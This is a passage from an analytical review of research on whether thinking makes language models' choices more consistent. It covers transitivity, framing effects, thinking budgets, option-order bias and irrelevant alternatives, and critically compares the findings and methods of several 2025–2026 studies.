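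Part of the gain from thinking may therefore come from more decisive choices. If thinking turned close calls into firm choices, more curves would be flat at 0% or 100%, so strict monotonicity would rise and fewer curves would have a significant upward trend. The table shows both changes for all three GPT-5.4 models, Opus and Nemotron. This explanation is an inference from summary figures, and Ajayi and colleagues did not test it. They interpreted the fall in upward trends among the GPT-5.4 models as a sign that thinking could not fully repair the models' preferences.

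Opus with thinking on had the highest strict monotonicity of the 16 configurations in the study and the lowest share of significant upward trends. 80.1% of its curves never dipped, but only 58.0% had a significant upward trend, so at least 22% of its curves never dipped and also had no significant upward trend. Ajayi and colleagues also describe its average curve as notably flat.

However, flatter curves cannot fully explain Nano's improvement. With thinking off, at most 25.3% of its curves could have had both a significant upward trend and no dips, because only 25.3% had no dips. With thinking on, at least 35.0% must have had both, because 58.2% had no dips and only 23.2% lacked a significant trend. Nano therefore produced more curves that rose without dipping when thinking was on, though some of these may simply have become less noisy. The same calculation is inconclusive for Mini and Standard.

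Ajayi and colleagues also fitted the statistical model to 80% of the combinations of version and comparison statement, and tested whether knowing an outcome's version helped it predict choices in the other 20%. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the statistical model rates the ladder's outcome as more likely to be chosen in a random trial where the language model chose it than in one where it did not. Thinking raised AUC in all six pairs, including GLM-4.5, where AUC rose from 0.942 to 0.952 even though strict monotonicity fell.

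But AUC is also higher when a model consistently prefers or rejects particular comparison statements. The fairer measure is the improvement over a baseline with shuffled version labels. With thinking on, this improvement grew for four models but shrank for GPT-5.4 Mini and Nemotron. A model can also have a high AUC and still have curves that dip often. For GLM-4.5 Base, which was trained only to predict text, knowing the version significantly improved predictions on 99% of ladders, but only 10.1% of its curves had no dips.

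The researchers defined a more direct check for noise, which resamples the observed choices and estimates how often the resulting curve would have no dips. They did not report its results, which would help distinguish firm contradictions from near-ties.

### What changed besides thinking

The prompt also differed between the two settings. The models had to respond with only "A" or "B" with thinking off, but were told to take their time to reason through the question before giving a final answer with thinking on. With thinking on, they could therefore reason in the visible response as well as in their thinking, so the results do not isolate the effect of the thinking setting.

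The reasoning prompt could affect choices by itself. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asking four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing generally made their choices more deterministic. Qwen3 8B's decisiveness parameter roughly doubled, from 0.31 to 0.61. Giving GPT-5.4 the reasoning prompt with thinking off would help separate the effect of the prompt from that of the thinking setting.

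Ajayi and colleagues also set the GPT-5.4 models' thinking effort to high but capped their output at 150 tokens for Nano and Mini and 200 for Standard. The cap for the other thinking models was 3,000. The scores exclude responses without a readable choice, so the lower caps may have removed the runs with the longest thinking, the same risk as in the study by Ge and colleagues. Those runs probably included some of the hardest decisions, so excluding them would make the remaining answers look more decisive and could have inflated the scores of these three models, which improved most. Even if the caps removed few answers, the gains came from very short thinking.

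### Different rankings in different runs

Other evidence on thinking and transitivity is limited, though thinking models also did better on the transitivity questions in the study by Tak and colleagues. Moral choices would be a harder test, because there are no numbers to compare when one act betrays a friend and another insults a religion. In the study by Wasson and colleagues, 36 sets of moral choices fitted a majority ranking, but the model chose in line with the ranking at least 90% of the time for every pair in only eight of them. Six of those eight came from GPT-5.2. Some judgements were fairly stable, with violations involving physical harm coming out as the worst or second worst in 28 of the 36 rankings. But the models ran with thinking off, and the researchers leave open whether deliberation would produce firmer rankings.

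Thinking could also make each run more coherent while leading different runs to different conclusions. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) suggests that a model's choices may come from several transitive rankings. If so, the answers pooled across runs can form a cycle, as in the earlier example of the three flats.

The seven models included two reasoning models, GPT-OSS 20B and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. On each of four tasks, the models compared every pair of 50 items, with each pair shown in both orders and with four wordings of the prompt. One task used characters from the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a runaway car must hit one person or another. GPT-OSS chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured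 sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues tested whether a single ranking with random noise could explain such patterns. They checked for strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that a model that usually picks A over B and B over C pick A over C at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. The models violated this condition far more than a single noisy ranking would predict, even when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately.

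This does not directly refute the utilities fitted by Mazeika and colleagues, because their formula allows some outcomes to have noisier utilities than others. Suppose A has a slightly higher average utility than B but a much larger spread, while B is reliably better than C. The formula then predicts that B beats C more often than A does, which violates the strict condition. But the formula cannot produce a cycle in majority choices like the one from GPT-OSS.

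To allow for several rankings, Chawla and colleagues fitted a model with up to five sets of utilities. In each comparison, it selects one set at random and chooses accordingly, with some extra noise. They measured the effective number of rankings, which is 2 when two rankings are equally common and about 1.4 when one accounts for 90% of the choices. On the Moral Machine task, the two reasoning models had the highest numbers:

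| Model | Moral Machine | Isotope half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| The other five models | 1.0–2.9 | 1.0–4.5 | 1.0–3.5 | 1.0–4.9 |

This is weak evidence that reasoning leads a model to weigh moral considerations differently from run to run. The reasoning models do not stand out on the other tasks, the seven models also differ in size, age and training, and the study did not compare thinking on and off in the same model. The highest counts are also uncertain. In tests on artificial data, the method worked well with up to four rankings but less well with five, and R1's result of 4.9 is close to the maximum the method allows.

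A model that produces several rankings does not necessarily have several sets of values, either. When R1 compared the populations of American cities, its most common ranking put Denver 41st out of 50, while two others put it third, almost level with New York. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. No difference in values could justify these answers, so the model seems to have made different errors about Denver on different runs.

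## Framing effects and the thinking budget

A model's preferences can also change because a question describes the options differently. This violates frame invariance if the outcomes are the same. Studies disagree about whether thinking helps, partly because researchers use the word "framing" for three different manipulations.

| Manipulation | Example | Must a consistent agent answer the same way? |
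|---|---|---|
| Redescribing the same outcomes | "200 of 600 people are saved" becomes "400 of 600 people die" | Yes |
| Turning gains into losses | "Win 3,500 for certain" becomes "lose 3,500 for certain" | No, because the outcomes differ |
| Adding a story that should not matter | A loan application gains an account of the applicant's hardship | Yes, if the lending rules exclude such stories |

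Only the first manipulation tests frame invariance directly. Ge and colleagues, whose frontier reasoning models hardly responded to the frame, used the second.

### The same outcomes in different words

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) uses a version of the classic disease-outbreak test of redescription, with 600 people at risk. One programme saves 200 people for certain, while the other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. The loss version describes the first programme as one in which 400 people die for certain. Both programmes have the same expected value of 200 people saved, so a consistent agent could choose either, but should choose the same one under both wordings.

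Chandramouli and Gernand gave six models this problem and three similar ones, about a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, and had them answer without thinking. Like people, all six chose the certain option less often when the wording mentioned losses. GPT-4.1 fell from 100% to 38% and Llama 4 Maverick from 84% to 5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its thinking turned off, had the smallest drop, from 97% to 70%. The size of the effect also depended on the exact wording. For one model, paraphrases that kept the numbers and the gain or loss framing changed the gap between the two framings by as much as 50 points.

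The study left out reasoning models because Ge and colleagues had found them largely insensitive to framing. But that finding is about turning gains into losses, so we can't tell from it how a reasoning model would respond to "200 saved" and "400 die".

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) came closer to answering this in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*. They wrote 240 scenarios about medical, financial, career and legal decisions and asked seven models whether to go ahead, with yes, no and uncertain as the possible answers. The prompts were paired, so one might give an 80% chance of success and the other a 20% chance of not succeeding.

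Recommendations differed between twins in 32.4% of cases. GPT-5 (33.4%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (32.6%), which normally think before they answer, were slightly less consistent than the chat model GPT-4.1-mini (29.2%). But the most consistent of the seven models, Qwen3-VL-235B (21.6%), also wrote out long reasoning first. These models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of thinking, but the results show that reasoning models can change their recommendations between twins.

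Direct reversals between yes and no were rare, at 0.6%. When a model's answer changed, it usually moved into or out of "uncertain", most often from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording. Random variation explains little of these changes. In a follow-up with three of the models, answers to repeats of the same prompt differed 7% of the time, compared with 34% for prompts with opposite wordings.

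Zhang and colleagues then tried two remedies. Telling the models to identify both probabilities and base their advice on them reduced disagreement from 34% to 23%. Stating both probabilities in the prompt reduced it to 7%, about the level of random variation. These models can easily subtract 20 from 100, so arithmetic was probably not the problem. A model can be able to convert one description into the other and still base its advice on whichever one the user wrote.

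### Six biases at four thinking budgets

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested directly whether more thinking reduces biases like this. The experiment used 30 management scenarios from an existing benchmark, five for each of six biases:

- **Anchoring:** an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it.
- **Framing:** gain or loss wording changes the choice.
- **Loss aversion:** losses count for more than equal gains.
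- **Escalation of commitment:** past investment becomes a reason to continue with a failing plan.
- **Availability:** events seem likelier when examples come easily to mind.
- **Confirmation bias:** evidence for an existing belief gets too much weight.

Each scenario had a control version and a version with the manipulation, and the models answered on a scale of 7 or 11 numbered options. Kraishan collected ten answers to each version at a temperature of 1 and calculated a signed score:

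signed score = k × (mean answer with the manipulation − mean answer without it) / (number of options − 1)

The benchmark sets k to +1 or −1 so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction typical of people. If an anchor moves a model's average answer from option 5 to option 7 on an 11-point scale, as it would for a person, the score is 0.2. If the anchor moves the average to option 3 instead, the score is −0.2. Kraishan also compared absolute scores, which count both shifts as a bias of 0.2.

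The seven models came from four families. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 ran with thinking on and off, so their training was the same in both conditions. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3's thinking version can't turn thinking off, so Kraishan compared them with their counterparts DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Instruct. The reasoning models had limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens. Kraishan made 12,350 calls, but discarded about 1,300 that asked R1 and Qwen3 for no thinking, because both models kept thinking anyway.

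### Requested and actual thinking

All the calls went through OpenRouter, which accepts a token ceiling for any of these models. What happened to the ceiling after that depended on the provider. The table shows the average number of thinking tokens that each model produced:

| Requested ceiling | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 thinking version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
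| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude never exceeded its ceiling, but it used far fewer tokens than the higher ones allowed, and doubling the ceiling from 4,096 to 8,192 added only 45 tokens. OpenAI's models accept an effort level instead of a number of tokens, so OpenRouter converted each ceiling into a level. GPT-5.1 produced nearly the same amount of thinking at the three positive ceilings. Nothing enforced the ceiling for R1 and Qwen3. When it was 1,024 tokens, 79% of R1's responses and 52% of Qwen3's exceeded it.

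Plotting bias against the requested ceiling would therefore have suggested an eightfold range of thinking, when the amount GPT-5.1 actually thought barely varied. Kraishan avoided this error by logging the tokens used in every call and analysing those instead. The same problem complicates other findings. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) reports that raising reasoning effort from medium to high made no meaningful difference to confirmation bias, but this result is informative only if the models thought more at the higher setting.

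### Little sign that thinking reduced bias

In all four families, the reasoning model's average bias was slightly larger than its comparator's. The pooled difference was +0.031 (95% interval −0.010 to +0.074), about a third of a step on an 11-point scale, and chance could easily produce a difference that large (p = .157). The comparators' average biases were roughly 0.25 to 0.29 in the three other families, so a reduction in bias of more than a few percent is unlikely on these scenarios.

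Bias also did not reliably fall as the models produced more thinking. Claude provides the best evidence because its thinking rose from zero to several hundred tokens with the same weights. The size of its bias stayed about the same. GPT-5.1's bias rose slightly, but this compares only no thinking with about 117 tokens. R1 and Qwen3 showed no reliable trend. The ceilings on their thinking had little effect on how much they produced, so most of the variation was incidental. No model averaged more than about 3,400 thinking tokens on any scenario, so the experiment does not show what much longer reasoning would do.

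The pooled figures hide large differences between the biases:

| Bias | Mean signed score | Direction in the seven models | Reliable across the five scenarios? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | Human direction in all seven | Yes |
| Framing | −0.336 | Opposite direction in all seven | Yes |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | Opposite direction in all seven | No |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | Opposite direction in all seven | No |
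| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | Opposite direction in all seven | No |
| Availability | −0.035 | Opposite direction in six | No |

The loss aversion score casts some doubt on the pooled comparison. Kraishan suggests that a risk-neutral agent maximizing expected value would produce the same reversal on these choices. If so, the options' expected values differ between the two versions of each scenario, and the measure counts correct calculations as bias. A reasoning model that calculated more reliably would then look more biased. Because loss aversion has the largest average score of the six, this could offset real improvements in the other five.

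The framing result does not have this problem if the two versions describe the same outcomes, because any shift is then a failure, whichever way it goes. Kraishan argues that the choice of scenarios is unlikely to explain a reversal shared by all seven models. But every model answered the same five framing scenarios, so a peculiarity in them could push all seven in the same direction. A scoring mistake could do the same, because some scenarios require the researcher to reverse the answer scale. Kraishan has released the scenarios and code, so others can check for both.

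Other experiments suggest that the direction of the framing effect depends heavily on the scenario. All six models that Chandramouli and Gernand tested shifted by large amounts in the human direction. In the study by Imperatrice and colleagues, Jev's probabilities moved in opposite directions on two versions of one problem. The five scenarios here show that thinking failed to remove a framing effect in this set, but they are too few to show that language models generally shift in the opposite direction from humans.

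Anchoring was more predictable. The irrelevant number pulled every model's estimates towards it, with averages between +0.11 and +0.20, and more thinking did not weaken the effect. Kraishan also tried instructing the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average, less than a tenth of the effect, and the reduction narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057).

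### Resistance to the human pattern

An earlier and much larger study, *The Bias is in the Details*, seems to contradict these results on framing. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on eight biases, using 220 scenario templates and more than 2.8 million responses. They concluded that reasoning models such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 resisted framing better than other models of the same size, with no comparable gains on other biases. The "DeepSeek-R1" models they tested were smaller Qwen and Llama models trained on R1's outputs.

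Their resistance score is the share of answers that do not show the expected human bias. The table compares three reasoning models with ordinary models of the same size and family:

| Bias | Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | R1-distilled Qwen 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | R1-distilled Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Anchoring | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
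| Representativeness (judging by stereotype) | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Reading meaning into ambiguous events | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Overvaluing losses | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Average of all eight biases | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

These figures only partly support the conclusion. Both Qwen-based reasoning models improved most on framing. But QwQ-32B scored higher than Qwen2.5-32B on all eight biases, and its gain on representativeness was nearly as large as its gain on framing. The large Llama model barely gained on framing and did not improve on average. The figures are consistent with Kraishan's on anchoring, where none of the three reasoning models gained much.

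An example from Knipper and colleagues suggests why reasoning might reduce framing effects. A patient must choose between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. Picking the second surgeon counts as biased, because the first has a success rate of 89%. The question includes both kinds of description and has a correct answer, which a model can find with one subtraction. The disease problem gives only one description at a time, so nothing prompts the model to convert "200 saved" into "400 die". Its two programmes also save the same number of people on average, so no calculation identifies a better choice.

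The two studies also score answers differently. A model that distrusts positive descriptions and always picks the negatively described surgeon would get a perfect resistance score on questions like this one without comparing the numbers, but Kraishan's signed score would record a strong reversal. Even an irrelevant answer counts as resistance, because only biased answers lower the score. Knipper and colleagues therefore show that some reasoning models make the typical human mistake less often, which is compatible with Kraishan's finding that wording still affects their choices.

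### Stories and rules

The third kind of framing adds information that should not affect the decision. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, wrote cases in which explicit rules determine the outcome. In one, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672 and the minimum is 680, so the application must fail. One version adds a vivid account of hardship and danger. Another adds a neutral passage of similar length on a topic such as a botanical garden. A third raises the credit score to 700 to check that the model responds to relevant evidence.

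Across eight models, the emotional stories changed approval rates by an average of −0.1 percentage points compared with the neutral passages. In a smaller test of two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the change was −1.4 points, with a 95% interval from −9.3 to +6.5. This interval includes zero, but it also includes changes well beyond the 3 points that Chun and Elkins treat as negligible. Only 581 of the 720 attempts produced valid answers, which adds to the uncertainty. The result rules out a very large effect on these two models, but a moderate one remains possible.

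In the cases with emotional stories, R1's readable thinking always mentioned the story and then dismissed it as irrelevant before applying the rules. This illustrates how thinking can filter out a distraction, but the instructions had already stated that such stories were inadmissible, so R1 did not have to work out for itself what to ignore. The other models hardly responded to the stories either, so thinking could have reduced the stories' effect only slightly.

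Payne tested models on stories without such rules. The five configurations included OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking on and off. Each scenario had a gain version and a loss version, with three options of equal expected value. In one sports scenario, a coach could secure half a point for certain, take a 50% chance of one point, or take a 25% chance of two. Payne scored these choices 0, 1 and 2 for risk, then subtracted the average score in the gain version from the average in the loss version. A positive result means the model took more risk in the loss version, as prospect theory predicts.

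| Scenario | Claude Sonnet 4, thinking off | Claude Sonnet 4, thinking on | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | +1.80 | +1.68 | +1.64 |
| Career change | −0.56 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Business merger | +0.08 | −0.24 | +0.08 |
| Maritime crisis | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.28 |
| Border dispute | +0.64 | +0.56 | +0.27 |
| Border dispute, in French | +0.40 | +0.45 | +0.13 |
| Trade route | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.08 |

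Thinking made almost no difference to Claude's framing effects. The average absolute effect across the seven scenarios was 0.57 both with and without thinking. The scenario mattered far more than whether the model was thinking, and the direction of the effect reversed in the career scenario for every model.

Not all of these shifts are inconsistent, because some gain and loss versions describe different situations with different sensible choices. In the gain version of the championship, the game is tied. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left, so it has good reason to gamble. This scenario produced the largest effect in the study, but that effect is weak evidence of a bias. The same objection applies in part to the military scenarios, where losing territory to an incursion may have different consequences from failing to gain some.

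Payne also gave o3 and GPT-4o the choices in purely mathematical form. Both models then always answered that the three options were equally good, for both gains and losses. Payne concludes that the framing effects come from the language of the scenarios. But the mathematical version was also easier in other ways, since the models could answer that they were indifferent, and one of o3's published solutions refers to a linear value function, which makes the decision-maker risk-neutral by definition.

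The responses to the military scenarios show that a model can calculate correctly and still be influenced by framing. According to Payne, o3 correctly calculated the expected values about 85% of the time. In two responses, it found that all three options were equal and then based its choice on details of the story. In one, it chose to match the rival state's move because conceding territory would reward the incursion. In the other, it chose to negotiate because that guaranteed a gain without military risk.

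This helps explain why reasoning models look much more consistent in some studies than in others. When one option is numerically better, as in Ge and colleagues' gambles or the example of the two surgeons, calculation leads to the same answer under any wording. In the disease problem and Payne's scenarios, no option is numerically better, so a model can calculate perfectly and still respond to the frame.

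### Literal reading as a possible mechanism

Thinking may also affect framing by changing how a model interprets ordinary words. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied sentences such as "Some boys play". Listeners usually infer that not all the boys play, although the sentence is logically true even if they all do. People also often take "A or B" to mean "not both". The study asked models which reading they would adopt, varying the amount of thinking while keeping the weights fixed.

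Thinking made 30 of 40 open reasoning models read "some", "or" or both more literally. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B inferred "not all" from "some" 51 percentage points less often, and GPT-5 did so 21 points less often at high effort than at minimal effort. But thinking made DeepSeek-V4 read "some" less literally, and the direction for Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the answer format. Thinking also made several models better at understanding indirect answers and figurative language, so it did not make models worse at interpretation in general.

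Kou and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning short at different points and forced an answer. With no reasoning, the model took "some" to mean "not all" 36% of the time. This rose to 52% after 128 tokens of reasoning and fell to 1% by the end. Qwen3-8B seems to generate the everyday meaning first and then discard it because "not all" does not strictly follow from "some".

Kou and colleagues did not test framing or sentences with numbers, so any link to framing effects is a hypothesis. But numbers can also be read in more than one way. Taken strictly, "200 people are saved" can mean that at least 200 are saved, and "400 people die" that at least 400 die. The certain programme might then save more than 200 people under the first wording and fewer than 200 under the second, so an agent could sensibly choose it only under the first. Payne cites human experiments by Mandel in which the framing effect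 on the disease problem largely disappeared after allowing for how people interpret the numbers.

If thinking pushes models towards the strict reading of numbers, it should strengthen the human pattern on the disease problem. But Kraishan found that, across the six biases, the signed scores of Claude and GPT-5.1 moved slightly further from the human pattern with more thinking, so the strict reading does not explain that drift. A model that reads more literally might instead be less influenced by the emotional contrast between "saved" and "die", which would weaken the framing effect.

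The amount of thinking could also matter. When Kou and colleagues capped Qwen3-8B's thinking at 128 tokens, it drew the everyday inference from "some" 37 points more often than with no thinking. The rate fell below the no-thinking level only with budgets above 512 tokens. If the amount of thinking has a similar effect on how other models interpret numbers, the 117 tokens that GPT-5.1 produced in Kraishan's experiment and the 1,600 that R1 produced could have had opposite effects.

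Researchers could test the hypothesis by adding "exactly" to both versions of the disease problem, so that they say "exactly 200 people are saved" and "exactly 400 people die". This wording rules out the strict reading, in which the numbers mean "at least 200" and "at least 400". If thinking changes the framing effect through that reading, it should no longer do so with the new wording.

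## Option order and irrelevant options

A model can also change its choice when the wording stays the same but the list of options changes. It may favour whichever option comes first, or its choice between two options may shift when a third, clearly worse one is added.

### How a position becomes a preference

A simple way to picture order bias, also called position bias, is as a fixed bonus for the first option:

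log-odds of picking the first option = advantage of its content + position bonus

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the two choice probabilities. They are 0 when the model is evenly split and 1 when it picks the first option about 2.7 times as often as the second. With a position bonus of 1, a model choosing between X and Y would behave like this:

| Advantage of X over Y | Picks X when X is first | Picks X when X is second | Average |
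|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99% | 95% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 38% | 60% |
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 50% |

The same bonus hardly matters in the top row but determines which option the model chooses more often in the middle row. A researcher who always listed X first would conclude that the model clearly prefers X, and one who always listed it second would conclude the opposite.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested whether option order affects choices between investment portfolios. A typical question offered an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, or 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The twelve models answered with a single token and no thinking. For the seven open models, the researchers counted how often a model chose the same position after they swapped the two portfolios. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher return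 and less risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% of those where the two portfolios were about equally attractive. Replacing the letters A and B with random labels made no meaningful difference, so the models seem to have responded to position rather than to the letters.

### Reasoning before choosing

The researchers asked four small models to reason before choosing, which generally made their choices more decisive. If position bias were just a hasty error, reasoning first should also have reduced it. The table shows the estimated position bonus, which is negative if a model favours the second option. The last two columns divide this bonus by the weight the model gave to each percentage point of expected return, to adjust for the greater decisiveness.

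| Model | Bonus, direct answer | Bonus, reasoning first | Worth in return, direct answer | Worth in return, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | 2.628 | 4.5 points | 14.4 points |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 | 1.520 | 3.9 points | 6.4 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 | 2.134 | 2.9 points | 8.2 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.305 | −1.141 | 1.0 points | −1.9 points |

Position bias grew in three models and reversed in the fourth, Qwen3 8B. Greater decisiveness does not explain the growth. The reversal is less striking because the direction of Qwen3 8B's bias depends on which portfolio pairs it is given. On a random sample of pairs, its bonus was already −0.97 without any reasoning.

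The researchers suggest that the written reasoning may rationalize a preference for a position instead of correcting it. The study prompted small models to reason in writing and ran them without a thinking phase, so it did not test reasoning training. A model that has learned to check its own work might behave differently.

### Position lock

Presenting every question in both orders is the standard remedy for position bias, but averaging the results can hide the bias. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) use the term "position lock" for a model that keeps giving the same letter after the options swap labels. They put 18 dilemmas with no right answer, mostly conflicts between values such as candour and care, to nine models, 20 times in each order. In a dilemma between fairness and total benefit, Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options swapped and chose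 fairness 93% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, so its average was 50% for each option.

Researchers often summarize such answers with an index of how firmly a model commits:

extremity = average over all dilemmas of 2 × |share choosing the first value − 0.5|

The index is 1 for a model that always makes the same choice and 0 for one that splits its choices evenly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered "B" 95% of the time, so its score of 0.06 isn't good evidence that it was neutral.

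To detect this, Won and colleagues counted a dilemma as locked if the model's more common letter was the same in both orders. An undecided model will sometimes meet this condition by luck. With 20 coin tosses in each order, the chance is about 34%, or 6 dilemmas out of 18. The researchers then tested the three most locked models again under different conditions:

| Model | Original software | Direct access, thinking off | Direct access, thinking allowed |
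|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 of 18 locked | 7 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18 of 18 | No usable answers | 4 of 18 |

Position lock fell at every step, but thinking doesn't explain the whole decline. Both Claude models had thinking off in the first two columns, so the first drop came from changing the software that delivered the questions. When allowed to think, Opus 4.8 did so for only 127 of 720 answers, and never on nine of the dilemmas. Its further drop from seven locked dilemmas to four is also small for a measure this noisy. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed far more, but it got different software and more room to think at the same time. Sonnet 5's original nine locked dilemmas were not clearly more than a model with no preference would produce.

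A separate experiment varied only the effort setting, using the newer Claude Opus 5 and English versions of the same dilemmas:

| Effort setting | Answers with thinking | Extremity | Locked dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 of 720 | 0.947 | 1 of 18 |
| Medium | 0 of 720 | 0.961 | 0 of 18 |
| High | 24 of 720 | 0.956 | 1 of 18 |
| Extra high | 81 of 720 | 0.925 | 0 of 18 |
| Maximum | 157 of 720 | 0.936 | 0 of 18 |

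Higher effort made Opus 5 more likely to think but did not change its position lock. Won and colleagues infer that, in this experiment, too small a reasoning budget did not cause the failure they describe. Even this limited conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because Opus 5 had almost no position lock at the lowest effort setting, so higher effort could hardly have reduced it. The experiment also changed how often the model thought, and does not show what effect longer thinking would have once the model had started.

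In another batch, with Korean prompts and thinking explicitly turned on, Opus 5 thought before most of its answers (492 of 720) but still gave the same letter in both orders on three dilemmas. The language and settings both differed, so this is no evidence that thinking causes position lock.

### Questions with a correct answer

Results on exam questions are more favourable to reasoning. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer to each of four positions in more than 14,000 questions and compared each model's accuracy at its best and worst positions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning narrowed this gap for six of eight models run with thinking turned off. The gap fell from 8.1 points to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4, and from 6.6 to 5.0 for Qwen3-8B, whose position bias on portfolios had reversed and grown.

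Li and colleagues also switched thinking on in two DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V3.2 became less sensitive to position, while DeepSeek-V4 had little bias left once it was reasoning step by step. When the models had to find an answer in one of 20 documents, accuracy usually fell if the right document was in the middle, but it varied less with position when thinking was on. The researchers examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking. In about two thirds of them, the version without thinking had failed to reconcile conflicting documents or to identify the most relevant one. Thinking seems to have helped by making the model compare the documents.

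Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, shuffled the answers to 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test for eight reasoning models. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for every model. That alone is weak evidence against position bias, because when correct answers are spread evenly, a model that favours the first answer gains on some questions and loses on others. Ku also found no significant preference for any letter, which is stronger evidence. Two small models got 25–30% of the questions right in one order but wrong in the other. These changes went equally in both directions, and the two models often gave different answers when Ku repeated a question, so much of the variation was probably random. The study shows that the eight models had little position bias, but it doesn't show that thinking removed it, because Ku did not shuffle the answers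 with thinking off.

The effect of answer order seems to depend on the type of question. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), models judged pairs of answers. The reasoning models tended to favour the last answer when the benchmark was based on human preferences, but position affected the same models much less on factual questions. The chat model DeepSeek-V3 showed a similar tendency, so reasoning training is probably not the only cause.

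The position bonus is a plausible explanation. Reasoning through an exam question usually adds support to one option until its content far outweighs any position bonus. Reasoning about two equally good flats may support both equally, so that the bonus determines the choice. Training may widen the difference, since a model that guesses by position on a mathematics problem often loses its reward, while one that always prefers the first flat does not. This explanation would also fit the gambles in the study by Ge and colleagues, where expected value identified a better option and order hardly affected the frontier reasoning models.

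A model may be able to find the reason one option is better, yet miss it when the options are reversed. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), where models had to pick the correct one of two mathematical proofs, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.0% of the time when the correct proof came first and 69.7% when it came second. *Tampered ML* (2026) had models choose between a research design and a copy with a planted flaw, and they often chose correctly in only one of the two orders. Among the more capable models, the explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw more than 86% of the time, so these choices were mostly not lucky guesses.

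### Adding an option that should not matter

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the relative preference between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. To test it, the portfolio study added a third portfolio with a lower return and more risk than either of the other two. It then measured how much the odds between the original two had changed:

score = 2 / (1 + e^|change in log-odds|)

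A score of 1 means the odds did not change, and 0.5 means they tripled or fell to a third. The models' average scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B. Transitivity scores were higher, between 0.86 and 1, but the researchers averaged the two orders before testing transitivity, which can hide cycles.

In the study's figures, 11 of the 12 models scored lower on reflexivity than on independence of irrelevant alternatives, although the study calls the latter the weakest condition. Reflexivity requires a model to treat two identical portfolios alike. The researchers give failures of reflexivity little weight because the investor ends up with the same portfolio either way. These failures are still a clear case of position bias, since the options differ only in their place and label.

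A low score on irrelevant alternatives may also make little practical difference. Suppose a model picks A over B 99.9% of the time, and adding the third portfolio cuts the odds by a factor of 15. The score is about 0.13, yet the model still picks A over B 98.5% of the time when it chooses one of the two. Decisive models therefore tend to score lower. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to hold the same attitude to risk more and more firmly, its score fell from 0.95 to 0.86 and then 0.50, while its transitivity stayed perfect. If thinking makes a model more decisive, it could lower this score without making the model's choices less consistent. A comparison of thinking on and off should also count how often the preferred option changes.

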